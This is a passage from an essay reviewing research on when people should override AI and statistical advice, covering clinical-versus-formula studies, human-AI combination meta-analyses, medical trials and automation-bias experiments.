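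The deeper disagreement is about the duty to exercise judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that when a decision could gravely harm someone, whoever makes it must be able to justify it with reasons that apply to that case. If there was evidence against the output, it is not enough to answer that the system has usually been right. Institutions keep a person in the process so that someone will treat the output as open to challenge, and a person who just defers to the system defeats that purpose. They say an error made by deferring is morally more troubling than the same error by a fully automatic system that someone had openly put in charge.

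A reliabilist can reply on behalf of the people the decisions affect. If a doctor who is right 75 per cent of the time decides for herself instead of following a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, 150 more patients in every 1,000 get the wrong decision. Those patients could reasonably ask why her duty to exercise judgement should matter more than their health. Jovchevski and colleagues can respond that this duty allows her to follow the system, provided that she has thought critically about the case and makes the decision her own.

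That narrows the dispute to cases in which she has thought about it, still sees evidence against the output and has no reason to believe the system is weak there. Suppose she sends such a patient home and he later asks why. She might say that the score already took account of his smoking and his scan, and that it has been right more often than she has with patients like him. That is a good answer for a reliabilist, if it is true. It is incomplete for Jovchevski and colleagues, because it explains why she trusted the software but not what about his case made sending him home the right thing to do.

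## Comparisons of person alone, system alone and both together

Researchers can measure whether a risk score is right more often than a doctor. They give the same cases to people working alone, to the system alone and to people who can see the system's output, then compare how often each is right. If people with the system do better than the system alone, they add accuracy. If they do worse, they would have been right more often by following the system every time.

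### Clinicians against formulas

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces these comparisons back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole from Illinois prisons. For each person, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and type of crime, favoured success. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions, and Meehl's 1954 book, in extracts in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives the results for two of them. When they predicted success, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the count. They also left some doubtful cases undecided,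 while the count covered everyone.

In another early study, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 first-year students. The counsellors had test scores, personal questionnaires and an interview with each student. A clerk put only two numbers, the student's school rank and aptitude score, into a formula. For women, the two methods were almost equally accurate. For men, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with actual grades, compared with 0.35 for the counsellors' predictions.

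Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with a formula's, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate, and Grove and Meehl later argued that the exception was a tie. Meehl was cautious about the result because little was known about how skilled the clinicians were, and some researchers had tested a formula on the same people they had used to build it. Nearly all the studies also involved predicting one of three outcomes: success in training, reoffending or recovery from serious mental illness.

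Grove and Meehl later reported on a much broader set of 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. The formula was clearly better in 64, the clinicians clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. A method counted as clearly better if its lead was at least about as large as 60 per cent correct against 50 per cent. The full analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), put the average advantage of formulas at about 10 per cent. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) examined 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

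In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and in none did they have less. They still made better predictions in only 8 studies, which weakens the argument for overriding a formula because one has information it lacks. Those 8 studies had no field or type of clinician in common, so Grove and Meehl could not identify an area where clinicians should expect to do better. But averages like these don't rule out exceptions as clear as the professor's broken leg, which may be too rare to affect the totals.

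Clinicians often objected that they used both methods, so there was no need to choose. Grove and Meehl replied that this avoids the practical question of how to turn a set of facts into one prediction about one person. One study in Meehl's book had already tested how well people predict after seeing a formula's prediction. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students after interviewing each for about an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable formula, and the other three were not significantly more accurate. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction still tended to do worse than the formula, although this result was borderline statistically significant. The formula did help the weaker counsellors, who predicted as well as the stronger ones once they could use it.

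### People and AI together

Experiments with modern AI show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

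Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the experiments' 370 effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone | 95% confidence interval |
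|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The bottom two rows are the most relevant to overriding the AI. When the AI was more accurate than the person, letting the person make the final decision usually made the results worse. When the person was more accurate, the two together did better than either alone. Whether the AI explained its advice or stated its confidence made no significant difference on average.

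The effect of combining people and AI also differed between creative tasks and tasks with a fixed set of options, and the difference was statistically significant. Combining them reduced performance in fixed-option tasks, which supplied about 85 per cent of the effect sizes. The result for creative tasks was positive, but it rested on only 34 effect sizes and could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person writing a document can provide the ideas and leave the routine parts to the AI, whereas in most decision experiments both did the whole task. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether this works better.

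The average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular system, because results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. Researchers identify the better of person and system after seeing the results, but a hospital has to choose beforehand, and in a small experiment the apparent winner may just have been lucky. Vaccaro and colleagues found no signs of publication bias in this comparison, but they did find some in the comparison with people alone, so the benefit of 0.64 may be too high.

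Most of the experiments also scored overall accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally. A doctor who slightly lowers a system's accuracy but catches a few fatal errors may still be worth keeping involved. These experiments generally don't show whether doctors do that.

### How a combination can beat the person and lose to the system

A person can gain a lot from an AI's advice and still reject too much of it. Take the earlier example of a person who is right 75 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The person's final accuracy with the AI's advice depends on the two reliance ratios:

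*Final accuracy* = 67.5% (both right) + 22.5% (only the AI right) × relative AI reliance + 7.5% (only the person right) × relative self-reliance

Suppose the person accepts 70 per cent of the AI's corrections and rejects 60 per cent of its wrong advice. They can clearly tell good advice from bad, and their accuracy rises from 75 to almost 88 per cent, but this is still below the AI's 90 per cent. When the two disagree, the AI is right three times as often as the person, so for every 10 per cent of its corrections the person rejects, they must also reject 30 per cent of its wrong advice to match its accuracy. This person rejects 30 per cent of the corrections, so they would have to reject 90 per cent of the wrong advice.

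A study that compares only doctors with AI and doctors without it could show that a doctor did better with AI, but not that the doctor's overrides had, on balance, made the decisions worse than the AI's alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and together they reached 69 per cent. The participants could have done equally well by using the AI's answer in a random 78 per cent of cases and their own in the rest. In another, participants classified pictures of birds. They were right 81 per cent of the time alone and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. No random mixture of their answers and the AI's could have done better than 81 per cent, so the participants must have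 been good at choosing when to follow the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the same pattern could appear even if people judged advice equally well whether they were better or worse than the AI at the task. Suppose people generally stick to their own answers, accepting only 40 per cent of the AI's corrections and resisting 95 per cent of its errors. If they are right 90 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent, their final accuracy is about 92 per cent, better than either alone. If the accuracies are reversed, the same behaviour gives about 84 per cent, well below the AI alone.

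Accuracy figures show whether human involvement improves accuracy, but not why people accepted or rejected advice. Participants in the hotel task could have reached 69 per cent by rejecting too much good advice, accepting too much bad advice, or both.

### Recent trials with doctors

Trials with doctors have had mixed results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which some doctors could use a chatbot and others used conventional resources. Access to the chatbot did not improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the chatbot alone did better than the doctors.

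*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI and also found mixed results. Nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts gained more. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. The review also cites reports on deployed systems where clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgement, and the AI made no difference to patients' outcomes.

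*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. The cases came from a set of 40 chosen to be difficult. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the doctors had no help and could not look anything up.

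After each consultation, the doctor could list up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the list included the right diagnosis in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. The doctors' first choice was also right more often with the assistant (57 against 47.8 per cent), but this difference could have been due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 11 per cent longer. The trial supports giving doctors the assistant, but doctors using it did not do significantly better or worse than the assistant alone.

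The trial also found a possible sign of over-reliance. The researchers planted no errors, but the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations in which doctors could see it. In 29 of those (57 per cent), the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. The researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the unassisted consultations, where doctors could not see its suggestions. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 47 of these, and the doctor's first diagnosis still matched it in 19 (40 per cent). Much of the apparent over-reliance may therefore have been mistakes the doctors would have made anyway. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the trial could not establish whether seeing wrong suggestions caused more errors.

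Cusacovich and colleagues found that the assistant helped most with the hardest cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and that doctors did about 8 points worse with it on the easiest. But they measured difficulty by how often unassisted doctors had missed each case, with only about three unassisted consultations per case. Some cases would have looked hard because the doctors who happened to get them did badly, and results on those cases would probably have improved even without AI. Likewise, results on some cases that looked easy would probably have worsened even without AI. The paper describes the finding as exploratory and lists the assistant's manufacturer among its authors' affiliations.

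In the ALLIANCE trial, certified software saved doctors time without making them more accurate. Johannes Knitza and colleagues gave 82 doctors in Germany and Norway three difficult cases in rheumatology, which deals with joint and autoimmune diseases. Half the doctors could use Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the European Union. The others could use any resource except language models, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reported that the first-choice diagnosis was right 33.3 per cent of the time for doctors with the software and 35 per cent for the others. Doctors with the software took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others.

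The software alone was right 33.3 per cent of the time, so doctors with ordinary resources had nothing to gain in accuracy by following it. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the doctors' accuracy before they consulted anything was 22.2 per cent in the software group and 23.3 per cent in the other. The software and the ordinary resources therefore improved diagnosis by about the same amount, but the software took less than half the time, which could be a good reason for a busy hospital to use it.

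More worryingly, the confidence of doctors in the software group rose from 39 to 57 per cent, still far above their accuracy. The researchers reported substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance in this group, though doctors in the other group were also overconfident. The study used only three cases, so a different choice of diseases might have produced quite different results.

At least one trial has shown that people can improve on a language model. In this 2025 trial by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, medical students using a model made more accurate diagnoses than either the model alone or students using conventional resources. The students with the model spent an average of 505 seconds on each case, compared with 287 for the other students. The extra time may have helped them check the model's suggestions, but the trial did not test this.

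AI systems are improving. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, consistently outperformed doctors at diagnostic reasoning, including on real emergency cases. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed suggest that overriding AI will do harm more often as it outperforms people on more tasks.

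### How radiologists combined AI predictions with their own

To find out why doctors fail to benefit from accurate advice, researchers need to know what the doctors believed with and without it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays but had no access to clinical histories.

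Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared each estimate with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen patient who has a condition above one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Most of the radiologists would therefore have agreed more closely with the specialists if they had copied the AI's predictions.

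Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18 per cent, but did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The predictions helped when they were confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when they were uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong, which was correct more often than not. These effects cancelled out. Clinical histories, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

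Agarwal and colleagues explain the results with a model of how people combine evidence. In simplified form:

*log(final odds)* = *b* × *log(strength of the AI's evidence)* + *d* × *log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)*

An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own (*d*), and would count only what the AI's prediction added to their own evidence. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own (*b* was smaller than *d*). They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

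For example, a radiologist sees a shadow and thinks the odds of disease are even. Taken alone, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by four. But the prediction is based mostly on the same shadow, so it adds only enough new evidence to multiply them by 1.5, which makes the correct probability 60 per cent. If she treats the prediction as independent, she will arrive at 80 per cent. If she also gives it half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5), she will multiply the odds by two and arrive at 67 per cent, so she will still move too far towards the AI's prediction despite giving it too little weight.

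This makes it hard to describe the radiologists as simply trusting the AI too much or too little. Agarwal and colleagues show that, in their model, giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its benefit but cannot by itself make people's decisions worse than they would have been without it, whereas counting the same evidence twice can. Telling the radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore not have been enough, because they also needed to work out how much of its evidence they had already seen.

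A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' own estimates with the AI's predictions reached an AUC of 0.88, better than the AI alone. The radiologists' estimates therefore added useful information, but the formula combined them with the AI's predictions better than the radiologists did.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should handle each case, taking into account the cost of the radiologists' time. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, and few to a radiologist who does. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol make a similar recommendation in a commentary described in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Under this arrangement, radiologists would have no AI advice to override in most cases. Agarwal and colleagues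 also found that showing radiologists the AI's predictions would be worthwhile in many more cases if they learned to combine the predictions correctly with their own evidence.

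## Laboratory experiments with the general public

In planted-error experiments, researchers can choose how often the advice is wrong and compare people who see the advice with people who don't. Most of these experiments use students or people recruited online, who are much easier to find than doctors or pilots.

### The first flight-simulator experiments

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without an automated aid in a simple flight simulator. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the task in detail. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times in just over an hour. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events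 and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers had told the students beforehand that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its six wrong instructions, although a look at the gauges or map would have revealed the errors. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, while 23 per cent followed every one.

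The students who had the aid did better overall despite these error rates, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked, students with it got 83 right and the others got 72. On the 12 where it failed, students with it got about 6 right and the others got nearly all 12.

The students over-relied on the aid even though they underrated its reliability. It was 94 per cent reliable, both in announcing events and in its instructions, but on average they put both figures at about 81 or 82 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Skitka said in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) that people like to take short cuts. The article also compares working with a computer to working in a group, where people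 tend to make less effort because they share the responsibility.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Unlike the students, who could always find the right answer on their instruments, people who ask a chatbot a question often have nothing to check its answer against. Their best alternative to following bad advice may then be to give no answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still decline to answer when an AI offers them an answer.

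In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the language model used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, participants with access to the AI could put the questions to the live model. In the later ones, they saw wrong answers that the researchers had recorded from it.

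| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know": without AI | "I don't know": with AI | Correct: without AI | Correct: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice always displayed) | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
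| 4 (advice always displayed) | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, participants almost stopped saying "I don't know" and gave fewer correct answers. In the unpaid part of experiment 4, wrong answers rose from 38 to 92 per cent. About 34 percentage points of that increase came from people who would otherwise have said "I don't know", and about 20 from people who would otherwise have been right.

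Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. In experiment 3 they had to request it, and in experiment 4 it appeared automatically beside every question, but they answered "I don't know" at almost the same rate in both. The two experiments had different participants, so comparing them could miss a small difference. Still, the result suggests that the AI summaries search engines now display can affect people who never chose to consult an AI.

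Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Without payment, average confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 was 29.6 for participants without AI and 75.9 for those with it. People who decline to answer tend to report low confidence, but this could explain only a small part of the gap. Refusals made up 17 per cent of responses in the group without AI, and even if all of them had a confidence of zero, the remaining answers would have averaged only about 36.

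Paid participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it made sense to answer only if they were more than 50 per cent sure. In experiment 3, payment reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 of the six questions, and participants said "I don't know" more often and were right more often. But in all three experiments with payment, participants with AI were still right only about half as often as those without it. At the rates in experiment 4, a typical participant with AI would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions under this rule, compared with 4 cents for one without it.

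Payment raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by similar amounts with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller increase with AI. The increase was far too small to undo the AI's effect on that rate.

### The effect of choosing questions the AI gets wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues chose these questions so that nobody could explain the results as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Following the AI did not help accuracy, but it may still have been reasonable, because participants had no way of knowing that the AI was wrong on these questions in particular. GPT-5.5 and other leading models answered most of the six questions correctly when the researchers tested them. Under the payment rule, copying the AI's answer was sensible for anyone who expected a chatbot to be right about films more often than not. Researchers count this as over-reliance with hindsight,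 but it isn't clearly over-trust.

The unpaid results are even harder to interpret. Wrong answers had no penalty, so participants had little reason not to enter the suggestion on the screen. The paid conditions are better evidence that people become less aware of what they don't know, and the rise in confidence also supports this.

The choice of questions also affects the size of the loss in accuracy. When all the advice is wrong, following it can only do harm. Across the unpaid conditions, participants were right 27.5 per cent of the time without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. If they would have been right 90 per cent of the time with correct advice, access to the AI would have improved their accuracy as long as it was right on more than about 23 per cent of questions. The experiments measure only the harm done by wrong advice, so they can't show whether people would be better off without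 the AI.

They also cannot show how often people reject good advice, because the AI gave none. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right. If they did, that would often be an improvement, because people would be giving correct answers instead.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

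In the first experiment, participants consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last two columns include puzzles on which participants had access to the AI but did not consult it.

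| Experiment | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 3, without payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The figure of 80 per cent exaggerates the AI's influence because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway, and participants did not record an answer before consulting it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure. Since people consulted the AI on only about half of the puzzles, this fall implies that its wrong advice lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points. Roughly a third of the wrong answers that people accepted were therefore mistakes they would not have made alone.

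On average, participants with access to the AI got about 51 per cent of the puzzles right, slightly more than those without it, even though the AI was wrong half the time. People working alone got fewer than half right, so the AI was a slightly better guide than their own reasoning. Participants with the AI were also more confident, at 77 per cent compared with 65 per cent, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the AI gave them more wrong answers.

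Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender if someone followed a wrong answer, which happened in 73 per cent of the cases in which people consulted a faulty AI. They did not observe how much people scrutinised the advice, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would count the same as someone who copied the answer without thinking.

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. This contrasts with the older result that people who scored high on complacency caught more of a machine's failures. But Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, so some people may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the AI.

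In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy on a puzzle without AI from 47 to 33 per cent. Among people under time pressure who used the AI at least twice, accuracy was 71 per cent when the AI was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong. A good system is therefore especially useful to people in a hurry, although a bad one can still make their answers much less accurate.

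In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92 against 88 per cent), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Even with both, these participants were 19 percentage points less accurate with a faulty AI than without one.

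### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Over-reliance can also harm people who never saw the advice. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) ran an interactive experiment in which participants made decisions under uncertainty for money, and the outcomes also affected others. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led participants to over-rely on it. They followed it even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment, often harming themselves and third parties.

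Older research suggested that people trusted algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants acted as university admissions officers and used information from real business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some saw their own results, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction that was close enough.

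The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, so the best choice was to use it. Participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than a person. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake. They compare this to a driver who excuses their own bad choice of route but stops trusting a satnav that makes the same error. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, is a form of under-reliance. The follow-up *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors.

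Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the reverse in six experiments. In one, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, all saw the same advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and then guessed again. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The first group moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice and the second group 30 per cent. The preference for algorithmic advice also appeared in forecasts of how popular songs would be and of whom someone would find attractive. Other researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected algorithm aversion.

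People can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's without trusting it too much. The advice in the weight experiment was almost perfect, so participants would have done best to adopt it completely. Both groups relied on it too little, though those who thought it came from an algorithm relied on it more.

The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that most of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it. Aversion appeared after people had seen errors, and Logg's participants saw none. The studies also made different comparisons. A person who picks their own forecast over an algorithm's may distrust algorithms, or may just be overconfident. Logg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing an algorithm with other people. When they let participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own,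 the preference for the algorithm weakened.

The kind of task also seems to matter. In studies that Logg and colleagues review, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. Input's *Researchers have found people trust algorithms over humans* describes an experiment in which 1,500 people judged whether a person or an algorithm had counted a crowd more accurately. Participants favoured the algorithm more as the crowds grew. Another possible explanation, which Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* raises as a question for future research, is that people are more averse to algorithms when deciding for themselves than for others.

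Seeing a system make errors does not always make people less willing to follow it, however. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, feedback after every puzzle showed participants that the system was wrong half the time, but they followed its correct answers more often than the control group did. One likely reason is that they could accept or reject each answer separately, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten students. Many decision support systems also let users decide case by case, so experiments that force an all-or-nothing choice may exaggerate how readily those users would abandon a system.

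### Advice that contradicts a stated judgement

In the experiments by Marcoccia and by Shaw and Nave, AI advice made people more confident. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld found the opposite in an experiment with 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Salvador (2026) describes the design in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much money to give another person, then predicted how much that person had given them and rated their confidence in the prediction. They then saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's own prediction. Participants were less confident afterwards, especially those who rejected the advice.

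A fall in confidence is a sensible response to disagreement. In the earlier example of the 75 per cent person and the 90 per cent AI, the person was right only a quarter of the time when the two disagreed, so someone who keeps their answer should usually feel less sure of it. In the film experiments, many people had no firm answer for the AI to contradict, so its advice may have felt like new knowledge. This would explain why the results differ, but neither experiment tested it. Everyone in the 440-person study also received advice, so confidence might have fallen anyway when people thought about their prediction a second time.

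The study also looked at how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy well, 48 per cent moved towards the advice when their confidence was low and 14 per cent when it was high. This is a good way to use advice of unknown quality. Among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, confidence made less difference to whether they took the advice.

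### Low stakes, unfamiliar tasks and artificial error rates

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. A wrong answer about a film cost 10 cents at most, and the students in the flight simulator were earning course credit. Payment reduced over-reliance in the film experiments, so larger stakes might reduce it further, but none of these experiments can show by how much. Real decisions also involve other kinds of stakes. A doctor who overrides a system and turns out to be wrong may have to explain the decision to a patient's family or a court, which could make her more careful or more inclined to follow the system.

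The tasks were also new to most participants, who spent an hour or less on them. They had little chance to learn where the system was weak, and often little reason to trust their own judgement. People who do a job every day might be better able to spot the system's weaknesses and have more reason to trust themselves, but this may not protect them from over-trust. Long use could also make them less watchful.

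The AIs in these experiments were wrong more often than most systems in use. They were wrong half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments and almost always in those of Marcoccia and colleagues. Even the flight aid failed on 12 events in 100. High error rates give researchers enough mistakes to study, but they make accepting bad advice look more important than rejecting good advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people rejected 7.3 per cent of the AI's right answers and accepted 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. If they did the same with an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, then in 100 consultations they would reject about seven right answers and accept about four wrong ones. People might well be less critical of a system that was so rarely wrong, and so reject fewer right answers and accept more wrong ones, but they could accept at most five wrong answers in 100 consultations.

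## Experiments that give professionals wrong advice

Researchers can test whether professional knowledge protects people from bad advice by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. They use cases with a known right answer, such as scans from patients whose eventual diagnosis is on record, so the wrong advice puts no patient at risk.

How much harm wrong advice appears to do depends partly on the comparison. Some researchers compare doctors' accuracy with wrong advice to their accuracy with right advice, and others compare it to their accuracy with no advice. The first comparison usually gives a larger gap because it also includes the help that right advice gives.

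### Mammograms and chest X-rays

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

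| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong. At these rates, they would have rated about 71 per cent of the 40 test mammograms correctly, and the inexperienced radiologists about 62 per cent. The system was right on 70 per cent, so most of the radiologists would have done better by always following it.

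All the radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the results do not show how many of the 12 they would have misread without one. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did measure performance without AI. Its 457 participants were clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. According to McKnight's Senior Living, each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with an AI's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one.

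The doctor Azra Bihorac reports in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026) that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. With the biased model, it fell to 11.3 points below the unaided level.

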